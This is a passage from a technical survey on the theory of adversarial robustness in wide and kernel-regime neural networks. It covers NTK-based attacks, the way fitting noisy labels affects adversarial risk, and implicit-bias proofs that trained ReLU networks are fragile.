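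So mirrored initialisation can remove all the fragility or almost none of it. On real images, attacks work even when the attacker knows nothing about the starting weights, which is the clearest evidence about the part of the fragility that comes from the data.

### Attacks computed from the kernel alone

Tsilivis and Kempe tested their NTK-based one-step attack on trained networks of the same two-layer ReLU form, with a fixed output layer, widths of 1,000 and 10,000, and small initial weights (standard deviation 0.01). They trained the networks on the squared loss using full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 passes through the data. One task was to classify all ten MNIST digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The other was to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each and a budget of 8/255. They trained three networks per dataset from different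 random seeds.

They subtracted each network's starting output before measuring, so the results describe what training added. The kernel's loss gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the networks' own gradients throughout training. Kernel-based perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from the network itself. By the end of training, both kinds reduced robust accuracy to 0% on both tasks, meaning that they caused the network to misclassify every image it would otherwise classify correctly.

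The CIFAR-10 result is more informative, because a budget of 0.3 is large for MNIST. The attacker does not need to train a substitute network or, in a variant that perturbs towards the decision boundary, know the test image's correct label.

Networks trained from different seeds had very similar gradients, all close to the kernel's. This could explain transferability, where an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Two networks that learn the same data through nearly the same kernel have nearly the same weak directions. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this only for two-layer networks in the kernel regime and recommend a broader study across architectures and datasets.

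### Robust and non-robust features of the kernel

To find out what these attacks exploit, Tsilivis and Kempe split the trained function into one part for each eigenvector v_i of K:

f(x) = Σ_i f_i(x), with f_i(x) = (1/λ_i) k(x, X) v_i (v_i·y),

where λ_i is the corresponding eigenvalue. They call each f_i a feature. A feature is useful if it predicts the labels of held-out images better than always guessing the most common class. It is robust if, used as a classifier on its own, it keeps some accuracy after a one-step attack on that feature.

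The first few features looked similar across seven kernels, which came from fully connected networks of different depths and small convolutional networks. On one image of a car, the fourth feature seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues. Many of the first 100 features, however, predicted the label well but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, and these looked like noise to a person.

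The kernel norm helps explain this pattern. The squared norm of f_i is (v_i·y)²/λ_i, so fitting the same amount of label information requires a function with a larger norm when the eigenvalue is smaller. A function with a larger norm can be steeper. These squared norms add up to yᵀK⁻¹y, which also determines how far the neurons must move. Gradient descent fits patterns with large eigenvalues first, so a network learns its robust features early and then gains accuracy from fragile ones. Tsilivis and Kempe say this is why robustness declines as training continues.

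### A classifier trained on perturbations

If networks use fragile but predictive features, adversarial perturbations should contain information about the classes. Experiments support this. Researchers train one classifier normally, perturb its training images so that it assigns them wrong labels, and train a second classifier on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. To a person every label looks wrong, yet the second classifier does well on ordinary test images with correct labels. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) cites accuracies of 92% on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 77% on CIFAR-10.

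They proved a version of this for wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, for any data distribution. The easiest case to state uses a loss that simply rewards a larger output of the correct sign, without limit. After training for time T on N examples, the one-step perturbation of an input x_n is parallel to

(T/N) Σ_k y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) x_k + ξ_n.

For ReLU, Φ is the probability that a random neuron is active at both inputs. The remainder ξ_n has bounded length, up to logarithmic factors. So the perturbation is approximately a sum of all the training inputs, each signed by its label and weighted by its similarity to x_n. The attack on perpendicular inputs has the same form.

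This is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, where the gradient comes mostly from the random start, as converting the units shows. Kumano and colleagues use inputs of length about √d, so the learned part of the gradient can reach order T√d, while the random start contributes only about 0.7, which is part of ξ_n. In the units of Wang and colleagues, the neurons' movement corresponds to a C0 of up to order dT. Because C0 grows with d, the data can determine the direction of the attack. The weights still barely move, because the proof requires the width to exceed d² times the squared training time, up to logarithmic factors.

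Another theorem gives conditions under which a second network, trained only on the perturbations with randomly chosen target labels, agrees with the first on a new input z. Each network is approximated by a function built from the training data, and the two functions must have the same sign at z and both be far enough from zero. If the length of the perturbations is proportional to √d, the required distances shrink relative to these functions as d grows. Perturbations of that length are a fixed fraction of the input's length, much larger than those needed to flip a random network's answer. Kumano and colleagues prove a similar result for perturbations added to images.

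The theorem assumes that the signs agree, which is a condition on the dataset. It does not require the first network to be accurate. It shows that the second network can recover the first network's predictions, including its mistakes, from the first network's perturbations. If the first network is accurate, the perturbations therefore carry real information about the classes.

### Defending a fixed kernel

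Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether keeping only the robust features would work as a defence. They ranked the features by robustness and built a series of kernel models from the most robust ones. For distinguishing cars from aeroplanes, this gave some robustness, with the best result at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. They conclude that some form of adversarial training seems necessary, at least for the models they tried.

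Adversarial training of ordinary networks changes the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 rotated further during the first few epochs of adversarial training than during ordinary training, and then settled much earlier. Its norm ended up orders of magnitude smaller, and a larger share of it lay in the top 20 eigenvalues, where they expect robust features to be. These networks were outside the kernel regime when they became robust.

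*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) proposes a defence that leaves the kernel fixed. It trains against perturbations of the kernel's representation of the input, rather than of the input itself, and the worst such perturbation can be computed exactly. If no allowed change to the input moves the representation by more than the feature budget, which limits the size of these perturbations, then the training objective is an upper bound on the ordinary adversarial one, so a small value guarantees a small adversarial loss on the training data.

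The strength of such a guarantee depends on the kernel. Between two inputs, a kernel model's output changes by at most the model's norm times the distance between the inputs' representations. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, unit inputs separated by a small angle θ have representations about √(θ/π) apart, so even a tiny rotation moves the representation noticeably. At a training input where the output is ±1, the bound rules out a sign change only for angles below about π/(yᵀK⁻¹y), where y is the vector of training labels and K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs. For random labels on n training examples, yᵀK⁻¹y is on average at least 2n, so with 1,000 examples the guaranteed angle is typically no more than about 0.0016 radians.

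## Infinitely wide networks trained to fit noisy data

With a mirrored start, the only randomness in an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime comes from its training data, so how easily an attacker can break it depends on the inputs, the labels and the length of training. Hou and colleagues prove that when the labels contain noise, a network that stops training early is about as robust as any method can be, but if training continues until the network fits every label, its adversarial risk grows without limit as the dataset grows.

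### The regression problem

Each training input x_i is an independent random point in the cube [0,1]^d, with a density between two positive constants. Its label is y_i = f*(x_i) + ξ_i, where f* is the unknown true function and ξ_i is noise. The attacker can move a new input X by a Euclidean distance of up to r, and the adversarial risk compares the network's output at the worst such point with f*(X). Even f* has some adversarial risk, because its value changes within distance r of X. If f* has bounded slopes, the change is at most of order r, and the risk is at most of order r².

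Hou and colleagues measure the smoothness of f* with Sobolev norms. The squared norm of order s is the sum, over all frequencies ω, of the squared size of the function's component at ω times (1 + |ω|²)^s. For a whole number s, this norm is finite when all derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. The functions with a finite norm make up the Sobolev space of order s.

The ReLU NTK belongs to this family. Its kernel norm is equivalent to the Sobolev norm of order (d + 1)/2, meaning each is at most a constant times the other. The order comes from a kink in the kernel. The two-layer ReLU kernel x·x′(1/2 − θ/2π) falls linearly as the angle θ between the inputs grows from zero, and deeper ReLU kernels have the same kind of kink. So does the exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖), whose Fourier transform shrinks like |ω|^(−(d+1)) at high frequencies. Its squared norm weights each frequency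 by the inverse of that transform, so the weight grows like |ω|^(d+1), which is |ω|^(2s) with s = (d + 1)/2.

### Stopping early

Suppose f* has a bounded Sobolev norm of some order s > d/2, and gradient flow runs until time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). Hou and colleagues prove that the network's adversarial risk is then at most a constant times

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all such functions f*. In two or more dimensions s exceeds 1, so the first term is r², the same order as the risk of f*. The second term is the ordinary error of learning a function from n noisy examples. The stopping time does not depend on r, so the trainer can choose it without knowing the attacker's budget, but does need to know s.

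The proof bounds how much the network's output can vary within the attacker's ball. Up to the stopping time, the expected squared Sobolev norm of the trained function stays below a constant. A lemma shows that, for d ≥ 2, the largest squared change in the function's output within distance r, averaged over inputs, is at most a constant times r² times the squared norm. Adding the ordinary error at X to this bound gives the result.

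For d = 2, s = 1.5, n = 10,000 and r = 0.05, ignoring constants, the two terms are 0.0025 and 0.004, and the stopping time is about 250. Training to time t mainly fits the label patterns whose kernel matrix eigenvalues exceed n/t, which is about 40 here. The noise lies mostly in patterns with much smaller eigenvalues, so the network has fitted little of it by then.

This result also limits the robust error of a classifier. Suppose the correct label of X is the sign of f*(X), and |f*(X)| is at least some margin γ for every input. An attacker who makes the network output the wrong sign causes a squared error of at least γ², so the robust error is at most the adversarial risk divided by γ². For this kind of data, when r is small and n is large, an infinitely wide network trained by gradient flow is both accurate and robust, which contradicts the universal claim.

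The assumption s > d/2 makes the result hard to apply to images. In 784 dimensions, f* must have derivatives up to about order 392. The constants also depend on d in a way that Hou and colleagues do not specify.

### Fitting every label

Hou and colleagues assume Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a bounded f*. If n r^d grows without limit as n grows, the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolant, the network that fits every label, is at least a constant times log(n r^d). In the example, log(n r^d) is about 3.2, which is hundreds of times larger than the two terms for early stopping, but the ratio between the bounds is uncertain because their constants are unknown.

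This happens because the attacker's ball contains training points. If the points are spread evenly over the unit square, a disc of radius 0.05 inside it contains about 79 of the 10,000. The network outputs the noisy label at each of them. The largest of 79 Gaussian noise values is typically about 2.6σ in size, so the attacker can move X to the training point with the largest noise and cause an error of about that size, give or take the small change in f*. The largest of k Gaussian values grows like √(log k), and squaring it gives the logarithm in the bound.

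More data therefore makes the interpolant less robust. If n rises from 10,000 to a million while r stays at 0.05, log(n r^d) rises from 3.2 to 7.8. With early stopping, the same increase in n cuts the ordinary error term from 0.004 to 0.00025.

The bound also holds at any finite training time beyond n^(6/d+1), a very conservative threshold that equals 10^16 in the example. Hou and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional to the distance between the two closest training points. For random points this distance is around n^(−2/d), or 0.0001 here, so the slowest label pattern takes a time of about n divided by this distance, or 10^8, to fit. Even with this lower estimate, their theorems don't cover training times between 250 and 10^8.

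### Any function that fits the labels

The argument about the noisiest training point does not depend on any property of kernels, networks or gradient descent. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves the corresponding result for every function that fits the labels to within some tolerance δ. Its lower bound is for the worst true function in a class, and the proof uses f* = 0. The bound of Hou and colleagues holds for each bounded f*.

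Allowing the fit a tolerance δ helps little unless δ is large. Peng and Yang show that interpolation does not worsen the adversarial risk if δ is above a constant times √(log n). But the largest of n noise values is about σ√(2 log n), or 4.3σ for 10,000 points, so a function with that much tolerance does not have to fit any of the noise. If δ is at most a fixed multiple of σ, the full damage remains. If δ grows more slowly than √(log n) and the ball is large enough to contain training points, the adversarial risk may still shrink, but more slowly than any power of n.

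Even attacks too small to reach a training point from most inputs do harm, because they can reach one from some inputs. When n r^d is small, interpolation adds about n r^d to the risk. This is roughly the chance that a training point lies within distance r of the input. With n = 10,000, d = 2 and a true function of smoothness 1.5, the attack starts to dominate the ordinary error at a budget of about 0.063 for a method that does not interpolate, and at about 0.00063, a hundred times smaller, for an interpolant.

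In high dimensions, the same geometry makes the theorem irrelevant to images. If the 60,000 training images of MNIST filled the 784-dimensional cube evenly, an attacker's ℓ∞ ball would need a radius of 0.49 to contain one training image on average. Real images are closer together than that, but the gaps that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured between images with different labels are several times the usual perturbation budgets. A function could therefore fit all the labels and still be constant within the budget around each image. Image classifiers must therefore fail because of how the network behaves between the training points.

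### Whether the gradient leads to the spike

The adversarial risk takes the worst point in the perturbation ball, however hard it is to find. Peng and Yang construct interpolants whose worst points a gradient attack would usually miss. They start with a smooth, accurate estimator and change its values only at the training points or within tiny balls around them. Outside those balls, the input gradient is the same as the smooth estimator's, so it contains no information about the changed values. In the two-dimensional example, the balls can have a radius of about 0.0006, and together they cover roughly 1% of the square. These functions have the lowest adversarial risk of any interpolant, up to a constant, yet a gradient-based attacker would mostly conclude that they are robust.

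The minimum-norm interpolant has wider spikes. For the exponential kernel in one dimension, the function between two neighbouring training points is a combination of e^x and e^(−x), which is almost a straight line when the points are close. An attacker who climbs from X reaches a neighbouring training point and continues through higher ones until the first local peak. Where noise dominates, about every third point is a local peak, so gradient ascent quickly produces an error of order σ but usually stops before it reaches the noisiest point in the ball. The ReLU NTK has the same kink as the exponential kernel, so it probably behaves similarly. If so, gradient ascent finds an error of constant size but not one that grows logarithmically.

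### Experiments on interpolation

Peng and Yang compared several estimators on one-dimensional data, searching a fine grid for the worst point. In one setting, the true function was f*(x) = x³ − x, the noise had variance 0.5, and the 80 training points lay between −2 and 2. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

| Estimator | Fits every label | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
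| Local polynomial regression | No | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights | Yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular kernel gives infinite weight to a training point at distance zero, so the estimator fits every label exactly. Without an attack, it is nearly as good as ordinary local regression, but under attack its error is five times larger. Its error also grows with more data. For another true function, with r = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 training points increased its error from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of ordinary local regression fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

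They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars, using 300 of them for training. With two input variables, weight and horsepower, training from epoch 30 to epoch 1,000 raised the ordinary error by 14% and more than doubled the error under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1. The rise was smaller with seven inputs, as the theory predicts. If the cars were spread evenly over the input space, an attack box of this size would contain about 12 training cars in two dimensions and 0.004 in seven. The error under attack was lowest at about epoch 20, and the ordinary error was lowest at about epoch 30.

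Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK solution over time for three regression problems: a sine curve in one dimension, a synthetic function in five dimensions, and medical data on diabetes with ten variables. In all three, the adversarial risk fell and then rose. It rose drastically in the one-dimensional problem and levelled off at a high value in the other two. The five-dimensional experiment cannot confirm their lower bound, although they present all three curves as confirmation. With 400 training points and r = 0.05, the attacker's ball contains fewer than 0.001 of them on average and log(n r^d) is negative, so something other than the noisiest point in the ball must have caused the rise.

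They also tried a defence that samples Gaussian perturbations of the input, discards the extreme predictions, and averages the rest. This kept the risk stable in one dimension, even after very long training, but performed poorly on the other two problems.

A real network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, trained on ten points in one dimension, showed the same fall and rise, with sharp peaks at the noisy points. The finite-width theory does not explain this agreement, because its bound on the gap between network and formula is 1.3 at this width if the constant is 1. In the two-dimensional example, each layer would need about 10^25 neurons to bring the squared gap below the ordinary error term of 0.004. Only the favorable result about early stopping depends on this bound. Peng and Yang's theorem shows that a finite network of any width is fragile if it fits every label.

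### Inaccurate even without an attacker

A theorem in *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) likely explains the five-dimensional experiment. It assumes that the inputs lie on part of a sphere, in any fixed dimension of at least 2. If a ReLU NTK network overfits noisy labels, meaning that its training error is below the noise variance σ² by a fixed fraction, then its mean squared distance from f* stays above a constant times σ², however large n becomes. The network therefore has a substantial error even without an attacker. The theorem applies to gradient flow at every time when the network is overfitted, so it also covers part of the stretch that Hou and colleagues leave open.

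The reason is the width of the spikes. A function with a moderate kernel norm cannot return to f* immediately after passing through a noisy label. Each noisy label pulls the function away from f* over a volume of about 1/n, so n of them together affect a constant share of the input space.

In fixed dimension, the fully trained ReLU NTK network is not accurate when its labels are noisy, which weakens the case that Hou and colleagues' interpolant supports the universal claim. The constant might be small in practice, and Haas and colleagues note that their proof does not show how it depends on d.

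They also show how to make such a network accurate. Benign overfitting is the name for fitting noisy labels exactly while the ordinary error still tends to its optimum. In fixed dimension, they find that it requires large derivatives, and they obtain it by adding a second, very narrow kernel to the usual one. Hou and colleagues study the version

k_n(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + n^(−1/5) exp(−‖x − x′‖ / n^(−3/d)),

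where k is the NTK. With n = 10,000 and d = 2, the added kernel has a width of one millionth, while neighbouring training points are about 0.01 apart. On the training inputs it contributes only n^(−1/5) times the identity matrix. Everywhere else it is practically zero, so the predictor there is

k(x, X) (K + n^(−1/5) I)⁻¹ y.

This is ridge regression, a standard method that by design does not fit the labels exactly. The narrow kernel adds a spike at each training point that makes up the difference between the ridge prediction and the label.

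The resulting function is accurate, but Hou and colleagues prove that its adversarial risk still grows like log(n r^d), because it fits every label. It is an accurate model that comes from gradient descent on a kernel and is vulnerable to small perturbations, but hardly any test input has a gradient that leads to a needle. (As printed, the weight n^(−1/5) appears too small for high dimensions. Typical small eigenvalues of K are around n^(−1/d), so beyond d = 5 the added term hardly changes the solution, and the smooth part overfits too. A larger weight should fix this without affecting the lower bound on adversarial risk.)

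Haas and colleagues translate the narrow kernel into a change of activation function by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to ReLU. In a two-dimensional experiment, they trained a network with this activation until it overfitted, and it still predicted well. When they put the trained weights into an ordinary ReLU network, the needles disappeared and the smooth signal remained. Switching to ReLU this way would presumably remove the vulnerability too.

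### When the dimension grows with the data

Hou, Peng, Haas and their colleagues keep d fixed as n grows, so any ball eventually contains many training points. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear regression with more input coordinates than examples and let the input distribution change with n. They prove that the minimum-norm interpolant's ordinary error tends to zero while its adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed perturbation size. The proof assumes the usual conditions for benign overfitting and noise that is not too small.

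For a linear model, the attacker's gain depends only on the length of the weight vector. Suppose a few strong coordinates carry the signal, and p weak coordinates each have variance 1/p, with p much larger than n. The weak parts of the training inputs then have length about 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The interpolant fits the noise ξ_i in each training label by adding ξ_i times the weak part of x_i to the weight vector. These terms sum to a vector of squared length about nσ². The weak part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to this vector, so the noise increases the ordinary squared error by only about nσ²/p. An attacker with budget α who moves the input along this vector increases the squared error by about α²nσ². With n = 1,000, p = 1,000,000 and σ = α = 0.1, the ordinary error from the noise is 0.00001 and the error from the attack is 0.1.

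This perturbation combines small amounts of all the training inputs, like the attack on perpendicular inputs in the kernel regime. It works without a training point nearby, and one gradient step finds it exactly, because the gradient of a linear model is its weight vector. It therefore describes what happens to images better than the spikes do.

Without noise, the interpolant's weight vector is a projection of the true one and cannot be longer, so Hao and Zhang attribute the fragility to fitting noise. Donhauser and colleagues, who also studied high-dimensional linear models, had reported in 2021 that interpolation can hurt robustness even without noise. The two findings are compatible. Donhauser and colleagues found that interpolants had higher adversarial risk than regularised estimators, but according to Hao and Zhang this damage was mild and no worse than the sensitivity of the true function.

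Hao and Zhang also show that if the signal and the variance are spread over many directions and decay slowly, no single ridge penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial error small. Hou and colleagues find no such conflict for early stopping, but they assume a fixed dimension and a smooth f*. Hao and Zhang extend their own result on the interpolant to two-layer NTK networks, though Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions on f* in effect reduce the network to a linear model.

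### Sensitivity at a typical input

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, also let d grow with n, and compare two kinds of kernel model. They measure the sensitivity of a trained model f at a new input z,

S(z) = ‖z‖₂ ‖∇f(z)‖₂,

and call the model robust if S(z) stays bounded as the problem grows. If outputs have a size of about 1, then 1/S(z) is the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, as a fraction of the input's length. For the two-layer network with random weights, S(z) is of order √d.

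This definition measures the slope at a typical input, not at the worst point within the perturbation budget. The needles of the spiky kernel would not affect it, because almost no test input lies on one. A bound on S(z) is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a robustness certificate, and a large S(z) proves fragility only if the gradient stays steady around the input.

The random features model is a two-layer network that trains only its output weights. Bombari and colleagues prove that if it fits noisy labels, its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), even when it has far more than the nd parameters that the law of robustness requires for a smooth fit. The activation σ must be smooth and have a non-zero average slope, E[σ′(z)] ≠ 0 for a standard Gaussian z, as tanh does. The theorem requires n to be below about d^(3/2), which for MNIST is 22,000 of the 60,000 training images. It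 also requires a width below roughly exp(d^(1/8)), so "any degree of over-parameterization" does not quite include infinite width. The bound grows slowly with n. At n = 20,000 it is about 5 if the constant is 1, which would allow the decision boundary to be a fifth of the input's length away from the input.

For NTK regression with a mirrored start and an even activation (σ(−t) = σ(t)), they prove the opposite. The sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm, where p is the number of parameters, so the model is robust in their sense once p is sufficiently larger than nd. However, the theorem also requires the width to be at most of order d, which excludes infinitely wide networks. Since p is proportional to the width times d, the theorem guarantees robustness only when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, which excludes MNIST.

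In their experiments, with d = 1,000 and up to 1,600 examples, the sensitivity of the NTK model with σ(t) = t² kept falling as the network grew, while with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. The difference was still visible on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The example of n perpendicular unit inputs, where the mirrored ReLU network's decision boundary is only about 2/√n away, shows why the activation matters, and works at infinite width. For σ(t) = t², the NTK is proportional to (x·x′)², and the trained network is

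f(x) = Σ_i y_i (x·x_i)².

The gradient of (x·x_i)² is 2(x·x_i) x_i, which is zero at every training input perpendicular to x_i, so the other inputs contribute nothing to the gradient at x_j, which is 2y_j x_j. If both labels occur, the nearest boundary is about 0.71 (1/√2) away, halfway to an input with the other label, and no classifier can do better.

The even activation forces f(−x) = f(x), so this network cannot fit the dataset of two opposite points with opposite labels. The mirrored ReLU network is as robust as possible on that dataset.

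## Networks that learn features

When training changes a network's features, no formula gives the trained function. The most successful proofs of fragility instead start from a theorem about the network that gradient flow approaches as training time goes to infinity.

### Where endless training leads

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and offsets,

f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j),

and train all its parameters on labels of ±1 with the logistic loss. Multiplying every parameter by a positive number α multiplies the output by α², which leaves its sign unchanged, so the classifier depends only on the direction of the parameter vector θ. The loss never reaches zero. Once the network labels every training example correctly, gradient flow keeps reducing the loss by making the parameters larger. Usually many directions of θ fit the data, and the tendency of a training method to end up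 at particular ones is called its implicit bias.

Lyu and Li in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020, identified this bias. If gradient flow ever labels all the training examples correctly, the direction of θ converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is the maximum-margin problem in parameter space. The goal is to find the smallest parameters that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Every minimum satisfies the KKT conditions, but other points can satisfy them too.

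A small ‖w‖ makes a linear model w·x robust, because the boundary is at least 1/‖w‖ away from every training input. Small weights don't guarantee robustness in networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that on some datasets every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the conditions is fragile.

For this network, the conditions imply that every hidden neuron satisfies

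w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i and b_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij.

Here s_ij is 1 if neuron j is active at x_i and 0 otherwise. The multipliers λ_i are never negative, and λ_i is zero for any example whose output is larger than the margin requires. Each weight vector is therefore a combination of training inputs. The random initial weights, which cause all the fragility in the theorem of Wang and colleagues on lazy training, do not contribute to this combination because the weights grow to be much larger than their initial values.

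### Small parameters and a nearby boundary

Vardi and colleagues assume that all n training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If ρ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the condition is

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(ρ + 1)).

Each label must also belong to at least a share c of the examples. Then, for every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width, the perturbation

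z = η Σ_i y_i x_i, of length at most of order √(d/(c²n)),

changes the output from 1 to −1 or below at every positive training input when subtracted, and from −1 to 1 or above at every negative one when added. Yet a two-layer network with n neurons exists that fits the same data and that no perturbation much shorter than √d can fool at any training input.

They illustrate the conflict with d training inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate of size √d, half of them labelled +1. Candidate networks can be compared by calculating ½‖θ‖² for each. Doubling w_j and b_j and halving v_j leaves a neuron's contribution to the output unchanged, so the least the neuron can add to ½‖θ‖² is |v_j| times the length of the combined vector (w_j, b_j). For d = 784, where each input has length 28, three networks that fit the data compare as follows.

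| Network | Total cost | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, w_j = 2x_j/d, offset −1 | 786 | At least 14 |
| One neuron per input, w_j = x_j/d, no offset | 28 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, w = sum of the class's inputs divided by d | 1.4 | 1 |

Vardi and colleagues compare the first two networks. With the offset of −1, an input activates only its own neuron, and an attacker must move it by 14 to activate another. Without the offset, all the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds, so adding a little of every negative input activates all the negative neurons at once. Removing the offset eliminates nearly all of the robust network's parameter norm. Merging the neurons of each class reduces the norm further and makes the network slightly more fragile.

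Under the KKT conditions, the network cannot have large negative offsets. The formula for b_j is the formula for w_j with each x_i replaced by 1. A training input with coefficient λ in w_j therefore adds λd to the neuron's response at that input, but changes the offset by only λ. Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a neuron built from other inputs has a response close to zero at x_i, and may be slightly below its threshold there but never far below.

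The proof has three steps, described here for a positive training input x_i:

- Every training example has an output of exactly ±1. If the output at x_i were larger, λ_i would be zero, and the output would come entirely from small overlaps with other inputs. This would require some other input x_r to have such a large coefficient that its own output also exceeded 1. But then λ_r would have to be zero, a contradiction.
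- Subtracting z lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight, so these neurons cannot raise the output.
- Subtracting z raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight. The first part of the perturbation brings all these neurons up to their thresholds, and the rest makes their combined response grow by at least 2. They must have enough weight for this, because they also have to produce −1 at the negative training inputs.

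The perturbation z depends only on the training data and works, up to sign, for every training input and every network that gradient flow could approach. Researchers have observed both effects in experiments and call such perturbations universal and transferable.

The condition on n limits the training set to about d/3 examples when the inputs are perpendicular, and to about a dozen when they are random with d = 10,000, since their inner products are then typically around 100. A corollary applies the condition only to examples that attain the margin exactly, but nobody knows before training which examples those will be.

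Experiments suggest the condition could be much weaker. Vardi and colleagues trained networks of width 1,000 on up to d^1.5 random inputs with random labels, for d from 100 to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest margin, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted label of all of these. To get close to the limit, they raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary training stops far earlier, and convergence to a KKT point can be as slow as one over the logarithm of the training time.

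### Accurate on new data, and fragile

A network fitted to random labels cannot predict the labels of new inputs, so these experiments do not show whether accurate networks are fragile too. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) answered this question for clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Each of k clusters has a centre of length √d and a single label, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate. The centres must be nearly perpendicular and not too numerous.

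Suppose the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster, and each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters. Then, with high probability, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions labels nearly all new inputs correctly, but a single perturbation of length at most order √(d/k) flips nearly all of these answers. This perturbation is proportional to the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate, but flipping its answers takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

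A linear classifier whose weights are the signed sum of the centres, divided by d, gives the intuition. It labels these data accurately, with outputs of about ±1, but its gradient contains all k centres and has length √(k/d), so an attacker can flip an input's label by moving it only about √(d/k). The network with one neuron per cluster responds only to changes along the input's own centre. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained networks, although nonlinear, are sensitive to all k directions, like the linear classifier. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is as accurate as the trained network and far more robust.

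This theorem meets most of the requirements of the universal claim. The model is accurate, a robust alternative exists, the perturbation is small compared with the gap between classes, and the fragility comes from training. The theorem's main weakness is its assumptions about the data. With perpendicular centres and σ = 1, its stated condition rules out even two clusters unless the dimension d is at least about 1.4 million. With noise √d times smaller, ten clusters need about 3,400 dimensions. The theorem also treats each cluster as a single point plus random noise, which does not describe photographs of one kind of object.

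### Averaged features

The KKT conditions describe only the end of training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows the course of gradient descent from a small random start, on clusters with exactly perpendicular centres, with the output weights fixed and only the hidden layer trained. After a finite training time, each neuron's weight vector is close to a nearly equal average of the cluster centres of one class, as in the network with the smallest weight norm in the table. A perturbation of order √(d/k) breaks this network, while the most robust network withstands perturbations of order √d.

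Averaging is enough to separate the classes, and the training labels don't require the network to distinguish clusters within a class. Li and colleagues then proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained to identify the cluster, rather than the class, learns the individual centres. Combining its outputs into the original two classes gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. They also report that finer labels improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

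For the same inputs, gradient descent can therefore find either a fragile or a robust network, depending on the labels. The remedy requires someone to identify and label the clusters, which is easy for digits grouped into odd and even but much harder for the many ways a car can look.

### An activation that keeps clusters apart

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two class labels and changed the activation function. Their neuron computes

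max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which is ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU response multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A larger p therefore weakens a neuron's response to inputs that do not point in its direction.

One comparison involves two classifiers for k clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. The first uses ReLU and has one neuron per class, which points along the average of that class's centres. The second has one neuron per cluster and uses an activation with a power p of at least 2. Both are accurate if the noise is small. The first fails at a perturbation length just above 1/√k, while the second resists any perturbation up to a length slightly below 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres.

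With ReLU, an attacker can add a small amount of every centre in the other class, and the responses add up linearly. Squares or higher powers make small responses much smaller, so the attacker gains nothing by spreading the perturbation across many centres. The mirrored network with activation t² in the kernel regime resists attack on perpendicular inputs for a similar reason, but Min and Vidal's activation also allows opposite inputs to have different labels.

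Gradient flow still has to reach the robust classifier. When the weights start very small, the neurons first change direction and only later grow. Min and Vidal show that, in the first phase, each centre of the matching class pulls an active positive neuron with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two centres. Under ReLU (p = 1), both pull equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 2:1, the same as the neuron's own components, so they do not turn it towards either centre. With p = 3, the ratio is 4:1, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

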